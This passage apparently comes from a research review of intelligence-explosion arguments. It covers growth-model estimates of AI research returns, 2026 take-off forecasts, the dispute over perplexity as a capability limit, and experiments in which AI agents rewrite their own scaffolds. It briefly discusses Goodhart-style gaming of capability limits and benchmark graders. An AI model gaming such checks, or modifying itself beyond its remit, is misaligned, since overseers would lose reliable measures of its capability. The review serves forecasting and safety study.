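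Thorstad points out that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show that returns stay high for 49 generations. The example also shifts from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been as intelligent as he was without being able to design a computer, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may not have been small. These objections defeat the example, but the thesis could still be true over a shorter range.

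### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude needs unusually strong evidence, and that two of the best-known defenders, Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, don't have it. Bostrom models the speed of AI improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence I and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I² and reaches infinity in a finite time.

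To argue that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom supposes that AI has doubled in capacity about every 18 months under constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Good ideas get harder to find in other fields too. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so it gets harder no matter who does it.

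This refutes Bostrom's reading of history, but an 18-fold rise isn't enough to prevent an explosion. Chips doubled in power about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling needed about 14% more research effort than the last. If the researchers were programs whose output doubled whenever the chips did, research effort would double each time while the effort needed rose by 14%, so each doubling would take about 57% as long as the one before. If the first took two years, all the rest would follow within another three. Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson from Intel, whose chips improved much faster than its spending grew.

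That calculation leaves out another of Thorstad's objections, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If designers can speed up nine tenths of a program without limit but not the remaining tenth, the program becomes at most ten times faster. In the example, the seventh doubling would take under a month, and nobody can build and equip a chip factory in a month. Bottlenecks are therefore a stronger objection than scarce ideas for hardware. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system would look for ways round an obstacle, whereas a heap of uranium bricks won't push the cadmium rod back out. Such a system could, for example, improve its software, which needs no factory. How far this would take it depends on the returns to software research, which Moore's law doesn't measure.

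Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Whether gains in chess look linear or exponential also depends on the scale. A fixed difference in rating corresponds to a fixed ratio of expected scores, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. It isn't obvious whether rating or odds better tracks intelligence. Thorstad is right that defenders must supply a measure of intelligence, and that this measure must justify the powers they attribute to superintelligent machines, but sceptics who call the gains "merely linear" are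 also relying on a choice of measure.

Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author respond to such criticisms in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is a fair practical reply, since a less extreme acceleration might still leave people too little time to respond. For the strong version, they offer evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model of when such growth would occur, which is the kind of support Thorstad asked for.

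### The exchange with Chollet

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, goes further than Thorstad in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answers it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the 2013 paper.)

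Chollet argues that the "no free lunch" theorem rules out general intelligence. Yudkowsky gives the usual reply, that real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones, and illustrates generality with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). It soon learns whether a coin favours heads, favours tails or is fair, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% probability. It can't learn that a coin alternates between heads and tails, though a person can. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the theorem doesn't stop a machine from being more general than people are.

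Chollet next argues that intelligence can't confer the power to take over the world, since people with exceptional IQs don't do so. Yudkowsky answers that the range of human ability is a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains share nearly the same design. No person could have reinvented the game of Go alone and beaten the best players, yet the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days of playing against itself. This shows that human limits don't bind machines in general. It is weaker evidence about AI research, since a Go program can determine the winners of millions of games with very little compute, while testing whether a new training recipe is better may take a large training run.

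The most important disagreement is about feedback. Chollet observes that science and technology already improve themselves, since better tools help to make better tools, yet progress is roughly linear because bottlenecks arise and returns diminish. Yudkowsky cites the world economy, which has grown exponentially, as a counterexample. But he broadly agrees that recent science has not sped up, and blames human institutions rather than the difficulty of the problems. He offers no measurement to support this explanation, and it matters which one is right because machines might escape bad institutions but would still face the same hard problems.

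Yudkowsky also considers what would happen if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster. He guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would still have to wait for experiments. This is the sort of quantity that the 2013 programme called for. A sceptic could accept the question and try to show that the speed-up would be nearer 2-fold.

Yudkowsky says his reply is meant only to judge Chollet's arguments, not to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. He largely succeeds, since none of those arguments shows that an explosion is impossible.

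### What became of the programme

In 2013, Yudkowsky stated his own position mostly in prose and presented the formal work as an open problem. He thought the whole project would be about the size of a doctoral thesis or larger, and wanted people who knew mathematical economics and could recognise an overfitted model. MIRI set up a private mailing list for qualified researchers, but would sponsor work only if it seemed likely to produce real answers for its cost.

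By 2017 Yudkowsky's emphasis had changed. In his reply to Chollet, he treated RSI as one input to a broader question about "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. Go programs had just improved extremely fast without redesigning themselves, so rapid progress did not require RSI. He still referred readers to his 2013 argument about returns on brain size.

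Later formal work has covered parts of the first and third steps, drawing on records of software progress that hardly existed in 2013. *Rebooting the Singularity* gives conditions for strong growth, much as the first step requires. Economists have fitted growth curves to data on AI research, replacing k with a quantity they can estimate, the returns to research (r). The second step, a common model in which Hanson, Thorstad and Yudkowsky could each find their own assumptions, is a different task because it requires opponents to agree on how to state their disagreement.

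## Growth models fitted to AI research

Most current forecasts of take-off do not model how a designer finds a better design. They use a method from growth economics that treats research as a black box and fits a curve relating effort to progress. This gives a formula for the speed of progress, which the theories of design and the proofs lacked.

### The growth equation

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI capability that a fixed amount of computing yields. If a new training recipe reaches the old score with half the computing, A has doubled. Let L be research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers at work. The models assume that

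growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant and the growth rate is a percentage per month or year. The exponent λ (lambda) captures duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast, because some of them try the same things. The exponent β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A has doubled, the same researchers make it grow only 71% as fast.

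If a company doubles its researchers and then keeps the number fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5, then slows as efficiency A rises, returning to its old pace after A has doubled 1.2 times. In general, each doubling of effort offsets the slowdown from λ/β doublings of efficiency, a ratio called the returns to research, r. When effort grows at a constant percentage rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. In McNerney and colleagues' search model, r corresponds to 1/(γd).

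### The threshold

As long as people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of computers, a doubling of A lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each gain speeds up the next. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and progress slows but never stops, whereas the chain reaction in a nuclear pile with k below 1 dies out. At exactly r = 1, A grows exponentially.

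With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and the growth rate rises as A^0.1. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7%, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. The sum 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + … is about 15, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 times the duration of the first. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last.

Physical limits would end the process long before infinity. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that better software could raise the effective amount of computing by about 13 orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings, before reaching those limits. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

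| λ | β | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 43 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 months | 1.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 months | 2.5 years | 10.8 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.6 months | 3.5 years | 65 years |

Davidson and colleagues equate ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, with one jump the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In 3.5 years, a company would get one such jump if r were 0.8 and about four if r were 1.2. Even the slower case would be a large change for society, since it needs no new hardware.

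However, the fast case assumes optimistically short delays. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes about three months, but the top row soon requires a doubling in half that time. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, take much less time and might make up some of the shortfall.

Also, r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 29 times as long as the first. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the difference between them determines how strongly.

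### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times efficiency has doubled over some period by the number of times research effort has doubled. Both counts are uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency has risen about threefold a year in image recognition since 2012 and about sixfold a year in modern AI models. If effort doubled every year, r would be about 1.6 for image recognition and 2.6 for modern AI models. If effort tripled every year, r would be about 1.0 and 1.6. A modest error in estimating how many people were working on the problem can therefore move r from well above the threshold to the threshold itself.

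Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found values from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI, according to Davidson and colleagues. These values count all research inputs, but automation increases only cognitive effort. Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore estimate the returns to cognitive effort alone in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They also allow for progress other than efficiency, since a better algorithm can give a company cleverer AI researchers as well as more of them. Their central figure is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

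That range is wide enough that the data are compatible with progress either slowing or accelerating. If λ stays at 0.6, then at r = 0.4 each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the last. At r = 3.6, each takes 74% as long as the last, so all the doublings together, however many there are, take less than four times as long as the first. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop accelerates on its own at about 50%, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

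The evidence for hardware is stronger. Historically, each doubling of research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Thorstad's figures for Moore's law give the same ratio, with about 21 doublings of chip power for 4.2 doublings of research. Davidson and colleagues expect the returns to thinking alone to be below five, but probably still above one. They give a 75% chance of acceleration if AI improves both software and chip designs, and 90% if robots also build the chip factories. But new factories take years to build, so the feedback loops with better odds of acceleration are also slower.

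Davidson and Houlden use their estimates in simulations to forecast AI progress. They start from an AI system that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing constant and vary how much automation speeds up research at first, the returns to research afterwards, and the distance to the limits of efficiency. In about 60% of the simulations, AI makes more than three years' worth of recent progress within a single year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and computing have each supplied half of recent progress, so with computing fixed, three years' progress in one year requires software to improve about six times as fast as it has been.

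*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes its results as "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement". A commenter on the online forum LessWrong thought the paper still did not emphasise this enough, and objected to the contrast between its crude inputs and the 40 pages of simulation and growth theory built on them. The complaint is fair about the paper's tone, but the simulation does show how wide the range of outcomes is, which a single best guess would hide.

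### Computing as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computers to run experiments as well as to think. If a company has a million times as many researchers but no more computers, most of them may have to wait for results. Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). For computing K and labour L with equal weights, the combined research input is

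(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

If a company keeps K fixed at 1 and multiplies its labour, its research input rises as follows. (For σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 |

When σ is below 1, labour and computing are complements, and extra labour alone can raise research input only up to a limit. Davidson and Houlden start with 30 researchers at 30 times the speed, which amounts to 900 times as much thinking. If thinking were the only input and λ were 0.6, progress would become 59 times as fast. If σ were 0.5, research input would at most double, and progress would become at most 1.5 times as fast. Uncertainty about σ affects the first year after automation more than uncertainty about λ or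 β does.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They fitted two versions of the model and got opposite answers. Labour and computing were substitutes in the simpler version, but complements in the version that accounted for how large the leading models had become.

The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments and the bottleneck eases as A rises. If an experiment has to be about as large as the newest model, experiments grow with the models and their number stays flat. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun found that ideas were scarcer than computing, but their model was tiny by design. The data cover four companies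 over about a decade, so it isn't surprising that the answer depended on the specification.

In 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil cited this sort of complementarity as one reason to expect full automation of work to take decades. A recent METR investigation of Anthropic seems to point the other way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns so far that would stop further acceleration. He adds that Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks redacted from the public version. The finding also can't show what would happen if the supply of computers stayed fixed, the case Davidson and Houlden simulate, because Anthropic is still buying more.

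### The November 2026 forecast

The most prominent forecast of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

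Lifland and colleagues' model simulates many possible futures, each with its own settings for quantities such as the returns to research. Their November forecast drew on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

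They kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In half of those, the superhuman researcher arrives by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because futures that meet both conditions have slower growth between the two months.

Lifland and colleagues checked this against simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to work on) gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI performs gave late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. They regard these extrapolations as conservative in that none allows for automation speeding up further, though self-reports may be exaggerated.

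Filtering is a sensible way to update a model whose structure is right. But the model had considered the surviving futures less than 4% likely, so they come from the edges of its settings. If the model failed because it left something out, these futures match November by accident and may go wrong in December. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach strong conclusions. The forecast also depends heavily on one company and one estimate. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old one, at the bottom of METR's range, the result would be much less surprising.

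The group's earlier revisions give an idea of how much its forecasts depend on the modelling itself. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Within a year, the actual speed-up was larger than in almost all the new model's runs.

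In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described another weakness. The model used the length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective computing it takes to automate coding, but nobody knows what length would count as full automation, or whether any finite length would. The update added an alternative based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

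Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the growth equation with λ = 0.6, multiplying the pace of software progress by 1.7 takes 2.4 times the research effort. If labour supplies only half of the research input and computing the rest (σ = 1), it takes almost six times the labour.

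In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reads the same report more cautiously. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says it would be surprising but not shocking if none had appeared by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are now overreacting to information they should have absorbed months before.

### Whether r stays constant

All these calculations treat λ and β as constants. At a threefold gain each year, efficiency doubles about 16 times in a decade. Running the equation for 43 more doublings extends it almost three times as far as anyone has observed, and applies it to AI rather than human researchers.

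A small drift in β would change the outcome. Suppose λ stays at 0.6, while β starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.01 with each doubling. At first r is 1.2, which looks like an explosion. After ten doublings r has fallen to 1, and progress peaks at about 1.5 times its starting pace. After 21 doublings progress has slowed to its starting pace. Published values of r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is far too wide for anyone to detect such a drift in the existing data.

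Drift could also go the other way. People have got less out of each idea as the obvious ones ran out, but an AI researcher might find ideas that people have overlooked for years. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks something like this could happen, with an avalanche of fundamental advances in training beginning as soon as 2027. His evidence is mathematics, where an upgraded OpenAI model began to answer long-standing questions one after another.

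If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress should follow a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date. Researchers can partly test this against past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Two separate straight lines predicted best, and the break between them seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

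This looks more like one good idea than a feedback loop. But it is only weak evidence against r being above 1, because people were still doing most of the research, and the equation predicts a hyperbola only once people no longer limit the research. Genewein and colleagues expect any hyperbola to bend into an S-shape well before it reaches infinity, as growth in finite systems usually does. They say nobody knows where the bend will come, and that uncertainty about exponential or hyperbolic growth widens so fast that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

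### Measuring software efficiency

Estimating r requires measuring A, which is capability per unit of computing, so it requires a measure of capability. In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed one that laboratories could share. He wanted them to agree on limits that none would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour, and such limits need a common scale.

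A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the "loss". GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it gave the right token a probability of about 37% on average. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%), and the model that produced the mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76 (47%). Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

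The measure is attractive for a growth model because it is a single number, it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions, and laboratories already know roughly how it falls as they add computing. A forecaster could use that relation to estimate how much more computing an old training recipe would need to match a new one, which would be the gain in A.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis of a limit. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewarded for success.

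According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, his examples compare loss with an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Three successive versions of Claude had almost the same loss, while their scores on the index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Measured by loss, efficiency barely changed across these models, although their abilities improved.

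OpenAI's curve shows the same problem over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell fast in 2026. An estimate of the returns to research based on this curve would have been near zero in late 2025 and very high a year later. OpenAI credits the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

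Even within the first stage of training, loss does not convert neatly into efficiency. Mint's *Explained* lists difficulties that Pachocki raised, one of which is that the lowest possible loss is unknown. This floor is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to computing to the power −0.1, and a new recipe cuts the loss from 0.8 to 0.7. If the floor is 0.6, the part above it has halved, which would have taken the old recipe 1,024 times the computing. If the floor is 0.3, that part has shrunk by a fifth, which would have taken about nine times the computing. The same drop in loss could therefore mean ten doublings of A or just over three.

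On the day of the proposal, David Manheim (2026) pointed out another flaw in comparisons between companies, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. The model that splits the text into 1,250 tokens has a loss of 0.8 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,500 has a loss of 0.67 per token and appears to have passed through Pachocki's window of new abilities. Companies could correct for this by reporting loss per word or per character. The effect may also matter within one company, since OpenAI changed how it splits text after GPT-4.

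Kaplan also invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A company under a limit on loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning and keep its loss above the limit. He prefers to combine several checks, including benchmarks run after all training and direct tracking of how much AI speeds up research.

Benchmarks have weaknesses of their own. A rise in an index from 127 to 149 can't be converted into an equivalent amount of computing without fitting another curve. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) mainly had difficulty with measurement itself.

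Reed (2026) takes the objection furthest in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that a laboratory of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, would keep improving on its own tests without becoming generally capable. He says that models learn what they can practise, and that for most work no record exists to practise on. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the program itself, while text about running a company is only commentary. He argues that simulation would not fill the gap, because researchers can't build a realistic test of a skill they don't yet understand, and because customers and voters reveal what they want only by responding to real offers. He also points out that on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

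If Reed is right, r could be well above 1 for measured efficiency while ability outside the laboratory rose only as fast as companies put AI to work and collected the results. He does not estimate how fast that would be. His argument is weakest for AI research, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement, because that work consists largely of code and experiments that can run inside a laboratory. A fast software loop could therefore produce an excellent AI researcher even if it did not produce a good military commander or chief executive. That researcher might then work out how to learn other skills from little data. Reed considers this possibility but doubts it, because he thinks nobody could tell a good general learner from a bad one without testing it on varied real problems.

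### Forecasting without a theory of design

With these models a forecaster can make conditional statements, such as that if r is 1.2, computing power doesn't limit progress and the first doubling takes three months, software will reach its limits in about three and a half years. This helps expose hidden assumptions. For example, someone who expects that outcome and also believes that experiments must be as large as the newest models has to explain where the computing power will come from. Forecasters can also use the models to find which measurements would narrow the forecast most. At present, a good estimate of σ would probably help more than a more precise estimate of r.

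These growth models don't explain why the exponents should keep their values when the researchers change. McNerney and colleagues could connect the speed of improvement to the number of components that each change affects, which an engineer can examine. But a fitted β summarises how hard it was for human researchers to find the next idea, and no part of the equation determines how hard it will be for an AI. A working theory of design might determine this, for example by deriving β from the structure of training recipes.

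Without one, forecasters have to wait and measure r, which has little effect at first. Suppose again that the first doubling after automation takes three months. Three doublings then take 8.4 months if r is 1.2 and 9.7 months if it is 0.8. METR's estimate of the present pace ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, so nobody could reliably tell these apart. Ten doublings take 22 months in the first case and 42 in the second, which is a clear difference, but by then software is a thousand times as efficient as it was at the start.

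## Experiments in which AI systems redesign AI systems

Forecasters who use growth models must wait for a long record of AI doing its own research, but experiments can supply a little of that record early. A small AI system can redesign itself dozens of times in two weeks. Researchers can hold its budget fixed, switch off one part of the process at a time, and check whether later improvements come more easily than earlier ones.

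An AI agent could change two parts of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the language model, which changes only through training, from the scaffold around it, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code. An agent can usually change its scaffold faster than its model, and can undo the change more easily. In the best-known experiment, the agent changes its scaffold.

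### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces its proofs with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model that stays the same throughout and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats the following steps 80 times.

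1. Choose a parent from the archive, the collection of agents made so far. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and propose one new feature for itself.
3. Have the parent write that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
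5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks is also better at improving itself, because editing its own scaffold is a programming task.

On the SWE-bench software tasks, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search. On all of Polyglot, the same agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The smaller gain is more trustworthy because the search picked the agent that did best on those 50 tasks, and the best of many scores is usually partly due to luck. The SWE-bench figure also comes from a subset, of up to 200 tasks, so the true gain there may be a few percentage points below 30.

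The new features were similar to ones that human engineers add. Later agents could view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage, and try a task several times before another model chose the best attempt. One run took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent checked by the benchmark's organisers, but fell short of the best commercial agents.

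Some of the gain carried over to a newer model and a different benchmark. The search had used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's scaffold scored 59.5% and the original scaffold 19%. The agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20% for the starting agent.

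### What the controls show

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system. In June 2026, Li, Li and Li collected the published results for these versions in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, without running the system again.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
| No self-improvement: the starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
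| Greedy choice of parents | 39.7% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. When the starting agent made every edit, the system still achieved about 60% of the full gain on both benchmarks. That part came from ordinary search, in which an editor of constant skill tries changes and tests them. Only the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot are evidence that improved agents were better at making improvements. The full system also kept progressing after the version with a fixed editor had slowed down. One run takes two weeks, so repeating the comparison often enough to measure these differences precisely would take a lot of computing time.

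The archive mattered even more, because some good agents had poor ancestors. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at steps 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements, like the one in Chaitin's model, would have discarded both.

Many edits broke the agents' ability to edit code. Li and colleagues point out that only 41 of the 80 agents in the full SWE-bench run (51.3%) could still edit code. In the versions without an archive or without self-improvement, the figure was 26 of 80 (32.5%). Scores also depended on how a feature was implemented. Two agents tried to add more precise editing, and one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%, so knowing which feature an agent was about to add was not enough to predict its score.

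Li and colleagues propose four criteria for "recursive self-design". There must be an AI system that a designer can inspect and change, an AI-driven process that proposes changes, a test that influences which changes are kept, and a rule that lets those changes become the starting point for the next round. They find that the Darwin Gödel Machine meets all four criteria and three related systems meet them only in part. The criteria distinguish redesign from tuning, such as adjusting how many times an agent retries a task.

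The four criteria don't distinguish a loop that speeds up from one that stalls. A system could satisfy all four, improve twice and then never improve again. Li and colleagues claim only that such redesign is feasible, and they stress that people still supply the first agent, the tools, the tests, the rule for the archive and the secure environment. They also propose a smaller experiment that others could run, but report no results from it.

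### Improving at improving

A SWE-bench score measures how well an agent repairs software, but forecasts of RSI depend on how well it produces better agents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that writes poetry, where getting better at poetry would not make it better at rewriting its own code. They also note that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system with the same lead author, people had written the step that turns test results into an instruction for the next change, and the agents could not alter it.

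Their new system combines two agents in one program, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program, including itself. They ran it on two different tasks, predicting whether conferences accepted research papers and writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. Then they tested whether it had learned anything general about making improvements.

The researchers defined a measure, improvement@k, of how well a meta agent can improve a task agent. They freeze the meta agent, so that the measure reflects its skill at that moment, and give it k attempts to improve the task agent. Improvement@k is the gain in score from the original task agent to the best new one, on tasks kept out of the search. In this test, the task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, which was new to the system, and the score was the share of grades that matched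 the experts'. The researchers allowed 50 attempts and repeated each test five times.

| Carried over from the earlier jobs | Median gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Of these experiments, this one most directly measures how much a system gets better at making improvements. Almost all the benefit came from the part that makes changes, and that benefit carried over to a task the system had never seen. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the new task, even after people had customised that system for the two earlier ones. The successful meta agents had written a tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory for storing lessons. One stored note records that a recent change had overcorrected, so that the new agent accepted 94% of the papers, and sets out stricter criteria for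 the next attempt.

The size of the gain is misleading, though, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, regardless of the underlying model's mathematical ability. Fixing the format would immediately produce a large gain. The original meta agent usually failed to do so in 50 attempts, so the transferred ones clearly had some useful skill, but part of that skill was fixing the answer format.

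Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether improvements compound. They let the system run for 200 steps on the grading job with self-modification switched back on. It reached 0.64 when it started from the transferred agents and 0.61 when it started from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The head start apparently brought the system to about the same level sooner. Starting from an expert-designed grader that scored 0.67 on the same tasks, the system reached 0.70. In programming, where the old assumption is most plausible, letting the system edit its own improver produced gains only about as large as those of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

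The researchers conclude that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model stayed frozen, the tasks were fixed, and the system could not change how it chose parents or scored agents.

*RSI-Env* (2026) lets the system train its model as well as revise its scaffold. In one case the system began with 82% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and reached 85% by revising its scaffold. The revised system then wrote 48 training examples, trained a new model on them and reached 88%. This was recursive, since the revised system made the second improvement, but the two gains were equal, so the case doesn't suggest that the second came more easily. *RSI-Env* also reports that gains on the target test can coincide with losses elsewhere, and that stronger outside improvers did not consistently produce better results. If that second finding holds more widely,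 it is a problem for Good's argument, which depends on abler designers producing better designs.

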